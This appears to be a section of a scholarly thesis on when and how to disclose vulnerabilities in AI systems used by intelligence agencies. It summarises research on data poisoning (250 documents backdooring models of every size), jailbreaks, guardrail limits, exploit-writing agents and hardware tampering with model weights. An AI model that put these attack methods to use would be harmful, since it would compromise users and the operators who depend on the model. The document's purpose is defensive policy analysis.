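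People who maintain open-source software soon began to receive several reports of the same flaw, and they discussed the problem on a public mailing list in a thread called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaw while the first report was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) had seen this happen in the Linux kernel within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) estimated that Samba, a file-sharing project, received more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs. By contrast, ROI AI (2026), a vendor, had reported a dozen or so flaws to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate.

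These are impressions, and none of the contributors offered a count that could be compared with the 2017 rates. But if Samba's figure of one third is typical, rediscovery is now more than twice as common as Herr and colleagues found.

*HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark, tested whether AI models could rediscover flaws that another AI tool had first found in real software. It gave the models the files containing the flaws and credited them only for identifying the same flaw, not another of the same type in the same file. Repeated runs rediscovered most of the flaws, although no single run did. Spreading the runs over several models worked better still, because different models miss different flaws. A real adversary would also have to work out which files to search.

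If a flaw is already public, it is hard to test what an adversary could do without the publication, because the solution may have been in the model's training data. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) therefore used flaws with no public solution. They built five software environments. Four involved flaws they had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately and vendors had not yet fixed. The fifth was a protocol variant they constructed for the study.

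Seven agent systems, each a language model with software that lets it run tools, had three hours per task to write an exploit or a repair. In some runs, the agents got a hint about where to look in the source code. The researchers wrote grading programs that scored each attempt from 0 to 1, so no language model judged the results. A repair also had to leave the software working.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
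|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three, including two where no repair scored above zero. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 on attack and 0.22 on repair, while Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.04 on attack and 0.22 on repair. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, nearly matched Opus 5 on attack, scoring 0.59. An adversary can run such a model on its own machines, where no provider can monitor its use. On a separate set of cryptographic tasks, repair scores were higher in both environments, so the result depends a good deal on the kind of software.

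The attack scores matter most for the first premise. They suggest that an adversary with a downloadable model can make progress on exploiting a flaw without a published account of it. They do not show that the adversary would have found the flaw, because the researchers built every task around a weakness they already knew about. Heldt and colleagues also chose software in their own areas of expertise, so the averages are not estimates for software in general. Attack and repair had different criteria for success, so a gap between their scores does not directly measure one side's advantage.

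All of this evidence concerns code. An agency's AI system contains plenty of code, such as the software that connects a model to its databases, and for that code the first premise is stronger than it was in 2017. But a weakness in how models learn or read is not in a single line of code where a scanner could find it. Someone has to think of it, and testing the idea often takes a lot of computing power. Nobody seems to have measured how often two groups independently discover the same weakness of this kind. Academics worry about another group publishing first, but those groups read the same papers and attend the same conferences, which a secret service's staff may not.

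### How long a secret lasts

Security by obscurity means relying on an opponent's ignorance of how a system works. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs rejected it for military ciphers in 1883, arguing that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Sooner or later someone will steal a cipher's design or work it out, and an army cannot easily replace a cipher that all its units use, though it can quickly change a lost key. Obscurity also keeps friendly critics from examining the system, so its owners may mistake a lack of known flaws for strength.

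An AI model has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. Its weaknesses come from its weights and design, and every copy shares them. By Kerckhoffs's standard, an agency should assume that its adversaries know which model it runs and how that model fails. That is a good rule for designing the agency's system, but it does not oblige a researcher to publish at once, because waiting for a repair means relying on obscurity only until the repair is ready.

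Software flaws can stay secret for a long time. According to The Intercept (2017), the exploits in RAND's collection had an average life of 6.9 years. About a quarter lasted a decade or longer, and another quarter less than 18 months. Flaws did not come to light sooner if they were severe or in widely available programs. The second premise is therefore wrong as a general rule, but whoever keeps a particular secret cannot tell how long it will last. Theft adds to the uncertainty. Herr and colleagues point out that one of the leaked NSA flaws enabled WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017.

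An embargo only needs to hold until a fix is released. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but it covered only 28 fixed cases. During a 90-day embargo, an outsider would disclose fewer than one flaw in a hundred at RAND's rate, while someone else would report about one in five at the Android rate.

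One contributor to the mailing-list discussion concluded that embargoes may no longer be worthwhile for flaws that a tool has found, because an attacker can run the same tool and start exploiting the flaw while the maintainers are still keeping it quiet. Bagnall's reason for keeping at least part of the old practice was that language models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, so it matters more than before that everyone releases the fix at the same time.

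His point concerns the time to exploitation, the interval between a flaw's publication and the first attack that uses it. Laboratory tests suggest that writing the exploit, one part of that interval, now takes little human work. Heldt and colleagues gave three agent systems 209 memory flaws that were already public, along with diagnostic output from a crash. The best system reproduced the fault in 201 cases and the worst in 161. Triggering a fault on a test machine is much easier than breaking into a defended network, so these counts do not show how soon the first real attack would come. On the nonpublic tasks, however, some agents succeeded without any published account, and they had no more than three hours. The gap between those three hours and vendors' median repair time of about a hundred days is a strong argument for repairing flaws before publishing them.

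The fastest vendors take much less time. Chrome's median for reports from outsiders was 36 to 45 days in 2026, and 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder. Publishing a flaw on the day it was found would still leave Chrome's users exposed for weeks.

The time between publication and attack varies more for weaknesses in AI models. If a paper prints a working prompt, a reader can use it within minutes without building an exploit. Poisoning is much slower, because the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the poisoned documents and train a new model on them. Developers who read a paper on the day it appears may have months to prepare for a poisoning method, but a prompt attack may already be in use against them.

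### What defenders act on

The third premise is false if taken literally. The repair times above are for flaws that researchers reported privately, and vendors fixed many of them before the public knew. But those vendors also knew about the Zero Day Initiative's 120-day deadline. The median repair times are just below it, which suggests that the prospect of publication determines how quickly some vendors act. Maintainers who received private reports in bulk did much less. *SoK* puts the share of such reports that led to a fix at 5 to 26%, a figure that predates language models.

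This evidence better supports a more modest premise, that defenders act sooner if they expect publication and that defenders whom nobody notifies can act only on what is published. Intelligence agencies are often not notified because they keep their use of AI secret.

An October 2025 study of data poisoning shows what such readers can learn from published research. Developers previously had some reason to think that large models were hard to poison. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach that percentage. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of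 Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every size with 250, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

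The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The model with 13 billion parameters was trained on 260 billion tokens (20 per parameter), so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to place about 155,000 documents of that length.

The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their percentage of the data when the researchers planted a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German, and when they poisoned the smaller data sets used to fine-tune finished models. Fine-tuning adapts a model to a particular task, and an agency might do it with its own documents.

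In an ethics statement, Souly and colleagues accepted that their paper might encourage attackers, and gave several reasons for publishing it anyway. Others had already published this kind of attack. They had not shown that the backdoor would survive the further training that commercial models receive, and they withheld their code and data. They hoped that publication would prompt work on defences, and they did not want defenders to be surprised by an attack they had thought impossible. They also argued that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect both the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents. The UK AI Security Institute also said it wanted to spur others to protect their models.

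Moving last helps a company that trains its own models, but an agency that buys a finished model usually cannot inspect the training data, and its own tests may miss a backdoor. The agency can still ask its supplier how it screens the data, though before October 2025 it may not have known to ask about attacks that use only a few hundred documents. A private warning to the largest AI companies would have reached the developers of the most widely used models, but not an agency that fine-tunes a model in secret or most of the academics who might work on a defence.

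It is less clear how much the paper helped attackers. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* points out that gibberish output poses little danger, and that attackers must still get their documents into the training data. But the main finding is what Bostrom would call an idea hazard. An attacker who had dismissed poisoning as impractical can reconsider after reading just the abstract, so withholding the code removed only part of the risk.

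Outsiders cannot easily learn whether a state service has acted on this paper or any other about attacking AI. A victim may never notice a successful attack, and one who does may be unable to tell whether the attacker read about the method or invented it. Singer and Graham's description of the Chinese army's training in deceiving AI suggests that there is demand for such methods, but does not show where the army gets them.

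### Whether anyone can repair the weakness

Even for ordinary software, repairs can be less reliable than they look. In another part of their study, Heldt and colleagues had attacking and defending agents take turns on the same program, with the attacker able to read the defender's patch. The defender changed the source code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. This result overstates the attackers' success because a repair that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail.

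A second measure avoids some of that problem. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 test intervals in which the defender had stopped the original exploit, and in 92 of them another exploit still worked. The agents also overrated their repairs to the nonpublic software. They reported 12 as complete, but nine of those did not earn full marks. An AI company or agency that has an agent write its patches would need to keep attacking those patches before relying on them.

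A fix made by retraining a model is harder to verify than a software patch. An engineer who corrects a faulty line of code can often explain why the fault is gone. Retraining changes billions of numbers in the model at once in response to examples. The developer can test whether the old attack still works but usually cannot locate the original weakness, and the retraining may make some other behaviour worse.

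Souly and colleagues' experiments show that retraining can work unevenly. When they continued training poisoned models on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poison through the data. In one case the backdoor weakened quickly at first but was later stronger than in another case where it had initially faded more slowly. With only three cases, the researchers did not claim to know why.

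Apostol Vassilev, lead author on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, published a mathematical argument in May 2026 that guardrails, the rules meant to stop a model from producing forbidden output, can never be completely repaired. The argument appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. According to a NIST press release, he built on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that there are limits to what anyone can prove within a system built on a finite number of rules. Adding a rule can settle a question that the old rules left open, but the larger set leaves other questions open.

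Vassilev applied this reasoning to guardrails. For every finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that gets past it. A developer who discovers that prompt can add a rule against it, but the larger set is still finite, so another prompt gets past it. The same is true however many rules the developer adds.

The result is narrower than the claim that AI cannot be made secure. It does not imply that any single prompt defeats every system, and it does not show how to find the prompt that defeats a particular system or how long the search would take. A prompt that would take centuries to find poses little threat, and NIST accepts that developers can harden a system until it is difficult to exploit. The result concerns prompts and guardrails, so it does not by itself apply to altered weights or to an image classifier that an adversary fools with paint.

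It does not rule out protection outside the model either. If an assistant has no connection out of a classified network, no prompt can make it send a message outside. Vassilev recommends limits of this kind, so that a successful attack does little damage and the operator recovers quickly. He also wants developers to employ red teams to search for new attacks before real attackers do, and to update the guardrails continually with what the teams find.

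Vassilev aims to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. That may be realistic against criminals but is much harder against a state service. He notes that exploiting unknown flaws in ordinary software has often required a state's resources. He adds that AI systems are harder to defend because they take human language as input, which gives attackers countless ways to disguise what they want.

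The argument partly supports both openness and restraint. Defenders who must constantly search for weaknesses benefit when many researchers search too and share their results. Vassilev adds that once attackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another system that shares it, so a warning about one model is useful to the operators of others. But adversaries also learn from publication which other systems to try.

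Whether publication makes a system safer depends largely on what the paper contains. If it lists ten prompts that defeat a model, the developer can block them, and the paper soon loses most of its usefulness to an attacker. Blocking the examples does not help for long if the paper also explains how to generate new prompts. But a paper that explains the method is more useful to red teams and probably better science, so an author who publishes only the examples gives up some of the benefit of the research.

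An intelligence agency may also receive fixes late. A commercial provider can update a chatbot for all its customers in an afternoon, but on a classified network, someone presumably has to approve the new version and transfer it before analysts can use it. Until then, the agency is running the old version, which anyone who has read the paper knows how to attack.

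## Whom to tell before publishing

The worked comparison of an attacker's and a defender's gains left out the option of a private warning, which gives the defender time to repair a system while the adversary may still be unaware of the flaw. In the invented case where the adversary was less likely to have the finding, the attacker gained 32 from publication and the defender 30, a narrow reason to withhold it. If the defender is warned first and has a 60% chance of finishing the repair before the paper appears, the attacker gains only in the other 40% of cases. Its figure falls to 12.8 while the defender's stays at 30, and publication is clearly better. In a case where the chance of repair is only 10%, a warning barely helps, lowering the attacker's gain from 16 to 14.4, against 5 for the defender.

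### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Computer security researchers give such warnings through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which has five steps:

1. The finder works out whose product has the flaw.
2. The finder privately sends the vendor a description, with enough evidence for its engineers to reproduce the fault.
3. The two sides agree how long the finder will wait before publishing.
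4. The vendor writes and tests a repair.
5. They publish, separately or together, and tell users how to protect themselves.

The finder must make a reasonable effort to reach the vendor but need not wait indefinitely for a reply. The fifth step matters because attackers read announcements too. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites the security firm Rapid7, which reported that attackers used more than half of the most widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure.

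Sometimes there is no vendor to tell. Lent and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a flaw in a medical implant whose maker has gone out of business. The patients have a right to know, but nobody can repair the device, and the news may only frighten them. Such cases are one reason for computer emergency response teams, which accept reports in confidence and pass them to whoever can act. One of the oldest, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken in reports, arranged repairs across several vendors and managed embargoes since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

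The procedure can work for AI. When Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to steal part of a commercial language model in 2024, they reported it to OpenAI and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk. The affected service had an identifiable owner who could change it for every customer at once. Many AI vulnerabilities affect systems that have no identifiable owner and cannot be fixed for all users at once.

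### Where the steps fail for AI

The first step assumes a flaw belongs to one product, but a weakness in how language models read text may be present in models from several companies and in every application built on them. An application's maker may be unable to repair a model it rents from another company, and often does not disclose which model it uses. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) point out in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that a researcher may then not know where to send the report. They want application makers either to forward reports to the model's developer or to state whose model they use.

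Notifying everyone takes a lot of work. Lent and colleagues observe that disclosure depends on personal correspondence, while their field rewards testing as many models as possible. Someone who tests an attack on thirty models may need to notify thirty vendors. Vendors may also not respond. Piao and colleagues recount that when Nicholas Boucher and colleagues reported a weakness to several providers of commercial language models, they received little response, and most of the providers did not fix it at the time.

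A waiting period of about three months suits a vendor that can write a patch in weeks. Setting one is harder for a weakness that requires expensive retraining, or that retraining cannot remove. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, because it says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If Google is right about a particular weakness, the finder can wait indefinitely or publish without a fix. But operators can still use the waiting period to limit what the model can access, which takes much less time than retraining. A sensible deadline for an unfixable flaw would therefore depend on how long operators need to set those limits.

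The fourth step fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can release a better version but can't recall the old one, and doesn't know who has it. LAION-5B, a public collection of images used to train models, had a similar problem. Its creators took it offline after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, but other developers had already trained models on it. They each had to decide whether to retrain or accept the risk. An intelligence service that has copied an open-weight model onto a classified network faces a similar decision, but nobody outside the service knows it needs the warning.

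### What researchers report doing

Lent and colleagues examined how far researchers who study attacks on language software follow the procedure. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", and found 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They checked each paper for a discussion of ethics, a mention of misuse, a statement that its authors had warned a vendor, and available code.

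Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics, and 37% mentioned misuse. None reported coordinated disclosure. 36% were effectively closed-source because the authors had released no code, or their link was dead or led to an empty folder.

No researchers reported warning a vendor, but some may have done so without mentioning it. Many had attacked small models they trained themselves, which no customer used, or older open-weight models such as BERT. Lent and colleagues think BERT's developer, Google, was still worth telling, because it still distributes the model and people still use it. Researchers who worked on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, did not mention disclosure either.

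Lent and colleagues estimated that the main language-processing venues had published about 200 security papers, 70 of which were in their sample. They chose papers from keyword searches sorted by relevance, so the sample is not random. The results do not cover computer security conferences, where disclosure has been customary for longer, or preprints, where they fear that practice is worse. The sample also ends in 2024, before many vendors began to accept reports about AI.

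Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers warn the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before any publication and record the warning in the paper. For an open-weight model, they suggest contacting the developer, the hosting platform or the researchers whose paper introduced the model. They also want researchers to release code where appropriate and to explain any decision to withhold it.

A notice period of 60 to 90 days is short for ordinary software. The median repair in the Zero Day Initiative's records took 96 days or more, so more than half of those flaws would still have been unrepaired after 90 days. But giving notice need not set back an academic career much. Peer review takes months, and the notice period can run at the same time if the researchers do not post a preprint on the day they submit.

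Submitting a paper already discloses the vulnerability to a few strangers. In another thought experiment that Lent and colleagues take from computer security, a reviewer learns from an anonymous manuscript that their employer's software has a severe flaw. Telling the employer would protect its customers but break the confidentiality of peer review. Many people who review AI papers work for the companies that build the models, so this conflict will not be rare. If authors warn the vendor before submitting, the reviewer does not have to make that choice.

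### What vendors accept

A researcher who follows this advice may find no one to contact. Piao and colleagues looked for a way to report flaws to each of 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market analysis firm. They searched the vendors' websites, the platforms that run reward programmes, and a standard file in which websites can list a security contact. They found no way to report flaws to 96 of the vendors (36%). Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than an email address.

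Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI in their policies. Companies that build models did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% having no reporting channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no reporting channel.

Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded particular classes of report:

| Class of report | Times accepted | Times excluded |
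|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept reports of most classes of vulnerability that an adversary would use against an intelligence agency, at least when they mention those classes. They usually exclude hallucination, the failure behind the false report about the Chinese ship. Amazon excluded it because such errors have no clear security impact for it to verify. That reasoning may be fair for a shopping assistant, but the spring's events suggest that it does not hold for a military analyst's chatbot.

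Two thirds of policies that mention AI also offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who keep to the rules, compared with 18% of policies that do not mention AI. This protection matters because probing a model for dangerous output usually breaks its terms of use. Some vendors bar participants who are from certain countries or under export restrictions, so a foreign doctoral student may be excluded from a programme that is open to a colleague.

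Piao and colleagues could study only what vendors publish. Some vendors run private programmes, and a company whose policy does not mention AI may still repair an AI flaw, as the maker of the programming tool Cursor has done. The study's sample represents mainstream commercial products, so it is a poor guide to the specialist contractors that build systems for intelligence agencies. Those contractors have less reason to invite reports from strangers.

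### Contracts that require silence

A reporting channel can also restrict what researchers publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that reporting programmes for the most serious jailbreaks bind finders to silence. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing even resolved vulnerabilities outside the programme without the company's consent.

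Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that almost all such agreements prevent people who find a vulnerability from ever warning governments or other developers. A researcher who discovered that a jailbreak also worked on a rival's model might not be allowed to tell the rival. If the finding affects an intelligence system, the contract could stop the researcher from telling the people who most need to know. A doctoral student who signs such a contract may also give up the right to put the result in a thesis.

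The companies have a real reason for secrecy, since an unrepaired jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, but that reason does not justify continued secrecy after the repair. Anthropic has shown that another arrangement is possible. Its unpaid programme for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyber attacks requires no such agreement. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other vendors, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure after the US government reportedly had access to Fable 5 suspended, but they infer this motive rather than prove it.

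Both writers have dealt with the system they criticise. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 with evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply. Their complaint concerns jailbreaks, the class of vulnerability that vendors are most reluctant to accept. It applies less to prompt injection or extraction, which ordinary security programmes often cover. They propose agreements that cover full prompts and dangerous outputs, let finders describe their work in general terms after a repair, and always permit warnings to governments and other affected developers.

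### One report for many vendors

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader reform in March 2025, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted researchers to describe flaws on a standard form, so that a recipient could quickly see which system was affected and how to reproduce the problem. Vendors would accept reports of a wide range of flaws and promise legal protection to researchers who followed agreed rules of conduct. A coordination centre would send each report to everyone affected by the flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how recipients might subscribe to reports by subject. Meta could ask for every report labelled with one of its models' names, and a government agency for every report labelled as cybersecurity.

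Legal protection attracted support from industry. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, endorsed the call on behalf of HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other firms and so stands to gain from more of them.

Part of the scheme now exists. *FLARE-AI* (2026), co-written by Longpre, studied 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found that even experienced researchers struggled to learn where to send a report, and that recipients did not pass reports on by default. The tool it presents asks a few questions and produces one report for several recipients. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the tool's release on 1 July. At that time, the tool was at the demonstration stage and delivered reports only to a few organisations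 that had agreed to receive them.

A subscription system would suit secret operators especially well, because an intelligence agency could ask for every report about language models, read the relevant ones and never reveal which model it used. But telling fifty subscribers about a flaw before it is fixed is much more likely to cause a leak than telling a single vendor, and an adversary has an obvious reason to subscribe. The centre would have to vet its subscribers and send some reports only to those who could fix the flaw.

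### When the user is an intelligence agency

A researcher who suspects that an intelligence agency relies on a vulnerable model can tell the vendor, a national response team or the agency itself. The vendor is normally the best place to start because it can repair the model for all its customers without naming them to the researcher. However, the repair may take a long time to reach a classified network, and it may not work on a model that a contractor has heavily altered.

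A response team is useful when the flaw affects several vendors or the vendor does not reply. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists from CERT/CC and a companion team for AI incidents review reports submitted through FLARE-AI. If a report warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and companies. They can also issue a public notice and give the flaw a number in the standard international catalogue. An operator working in secret can act on such a notice without identifying itself, but its adversaries can read it the same day.

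Writing to the agency is the most direct route but often the least productive. The US defence department, which includes the NSA, has accepted vulnerability reports from the public since 2016, but its programme covers only systems that the public can reach. An agency that receives a report about a classified system may be unable to confirm that the system exists, let alone that staff have repaired it. Because researchers may not learn of a repair, they cannot wait for one before publishing and have to choose a date and announce it. Their report should describe the weakness and the public models that have it, but should not guess at the agency's own systems, because a correct guess sent by email could be more sensitive than the finding.

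Researchers outside the United States face a similar choice, but the response team may be more closely tied to intelligence agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which handles serious incidents and receives reports about government websites, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so a researcher who warns the centre also warns GCHQ.

Nationality complicates the choice of whom to tell. If a Canadian student in Germany finds a flaw in an American model, three governments may have an interest in it. If the student tells only one, that government's intelligence service learns of the flaw before the others do. Reporting it to the vendor favours none of them, at least at first.

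### The vulnerabilities equities process

The main objection to telling a government about a flaw is that it may keep the flaw secret for its own use. Intelligence agencies exploit unrepaired flaws to break into foreign computers, and the NSA both protects American military networks and spies on foreign ones. The United States settles this conflict through the vulnerabilities equities process, in which "equities" means the interests of different parts of the government in a flaw.

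The White House published the current charter in November 2017. An agency that finds or acquires a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA if the flaw is new and not publicly known. The secretariat circulates it to other agencies, including the CIA and the departments of Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security. Their representatives on a review board consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement, and how keeping it secret might affect American companies and foreign relations. If they cannot agree, they vote. The government then tells the vendor or keeps the flaw secret, and each year it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

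The charter predates modern language models and does not mention AI. A bug in the software that runs a model is an ordinary software flaw, so the process should cover it. It is less clear whether the process covers weaknesses in the model itself. The charter excludes the misuse of a product's existing features and the discovery that a product lacks security by design. Prompt injection arguably fits either description, because a model that follows an instruction in a document is working much as its developer built it. The same could be said of an image classifier that an adversary deceives with paint. An agency could therefore hold such a finding without submitting it for review.

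Outsiders have little evidence of how often the government keeps flaws secret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023, but not how many they kept secret. The NSA kept the flaw behind the WannaCry worm secret for years, and told Microsoft only after it had apparently lost control of the exploit.

The charter also exempts flaws that were found by security researchers and are due for rapid disclosure. A researcher can use this exemption to answer the objection. If the vendor already knows and the publication date is fixed, the government cannot keep the flaw secret for long. It could still exploit the flaw in the meantime against targets that have not yet been patched. The risk is greater when a researcher tells only the government and lets it decide whether to tell the vendor.

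### China's reporting rules

China settles the same conflict by law. Regulations in force since 1 September 2021 require a company that provides a networked product in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, so the ministry often hears about the flaw before there is a repair.

The regulations encourage individual researchers to report to the ministry but do not hold them to the same deadline. A researcher who wants to publish before the vendor has a fix must first report to the authorities, who assess the case. Researchers may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Chinese media reported an early example of enforcement in December 2021. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and told its maintainers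 at the Apache Software Foundation. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2023 that reports sent to the ministry reach bodies connected to China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested a year earlier that the rule might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more unknown flaws. The timing fits, but Microsoft did not trace any particular attack to a report.

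The American process starts with flaws that agencies already hold, and it does not force companies to hand over the flaws that researchers report to them. Both systems let the government keep a flaw secret, but China's also gives the government a steady supply of flaws. American researchers can avoid the government by writing only to the vendor. In China, the vendor must pass the report to the ministry within two days, at least for ordinary software flaws.

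These rules make the first two steps of coordinated disclosure harder for AI than for most software. Suppose one weakness affects an American model and several Chinese open-weight models used worldwide. If the researcher tells every vendor on the same day, the Chinese state may have the details months before the American vendor finishes its fix. If the researcher leaves out the Chinese vendors, the users of their models get no protection, though most have no connection to the Chinese state. A compromise would be to tell the Chinese vendors shortly before publication. This gives them less time to fix the weakness, but fixes to open-weight models reach existing users slowly anyway.

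### The Eclypsium case

A disclosure in October 2026 involved many of these recipients. Researchers at the security firm Eclypsium altered a model's weights through the data-centre equipment it ran on. They greatly increased the probability the model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, according to a CNN story carried by Scripps News. In another test, the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home rather than go to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign that anything had changed.

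The attacker first needs access to a network connected to one of the small computers that help run a data centre's servers. Some security settings must also be switched off. Eclypsium thought states such as China, Russia and the United States could carry out such an attack against a chosen user. It demonstrated the attack on Nvidia's equipment but said other makers' hardware could have the same weakness.

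Eclypsium worked with Nvidia on the protections and briefed the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian federal networks. CNN asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the research because their models run on Nvidia chips, but it did not report whether Eclypsium had contacted them. CNN also did not report when the briefings took place, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice anyone had. The published account described the conditions and effects of the attack but gave no instructions for repeating it.

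Nvidia replied that it had reviewed the hypothetical scenarios and "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of", and that strong memory protection would block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them.

The record mostly supports Nvidia on novelty. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN, saw no reason to doubt the results but considered the attack fundamentally the same as others that reach a computer's memory directly. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a conference talk by Lyakhov and Michael of Eclypsium, described an attack on a server's memory through the same kind of component. Academics had also already changed model weights through hardware. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports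 on a 2025 paper showing that changing a single bit, the smallest unit of stored data, could make a model far less accurate.

Eclypsium showed a consequence that matters to intelligence analysts. A shifted estimate about Taiwan would be as hard to notice as targeted poisoning, because analysts have no correct figure to compare it with. The researchers did not test a classified system, and the story leaves out the size of the shift and the model they used. The company also stands to gain commercially from concern about hardware. Even so, both outside specialists found the work credible.

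The protection already exists, so publication helps only if operators check their settings. Briefing the NSA was sensible for the defence of American military networks, and the agency could not keep the flaw to itself because Nvidia already knew about it. But the NSA could still use the same method against a foreign data centre whose operator had left the protection off. Eclypsium could brief one chip maker and two agencies, but it needed public disclosure to reach every organisation that runs an AI model on vulnerable equipment, because it could not have contacted them all and some would never have admitted to running one.

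## Publishing in part: omission, delay and restricted access

Eclypsium published its findings without instructions for repeating the attack. Authors who want to publish only part of their work can leave something out permanently, hold it back until a fix is ready, or share it only with people they have vetted. How well each option works depends mainly on what they withhold.

### What an author can leave out

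| Withheld | What an adversary loses | What a reviewer can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of the result | Any sign that the attack is possible | Anything at all |
| The target | Knowledge of which system to attack | Whether the system was a fair test, and whether anyone uses it |
| The method | The route from the idea to a working attack | Whether the result follows from what the author did |
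| The code | Engineering time | Programming errors, and settings the paper does not mention |
| The data | Ready-made examples of the attack | Whether the author picked the cases that worked |

An author who holds back a finding can publish a cryptographic hash of the write-up and use it later to prove when they had the finding. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the hash, but once the author releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. This would help a doctoral student who fears losing credit by waiting, though it would not prove that the result is right.

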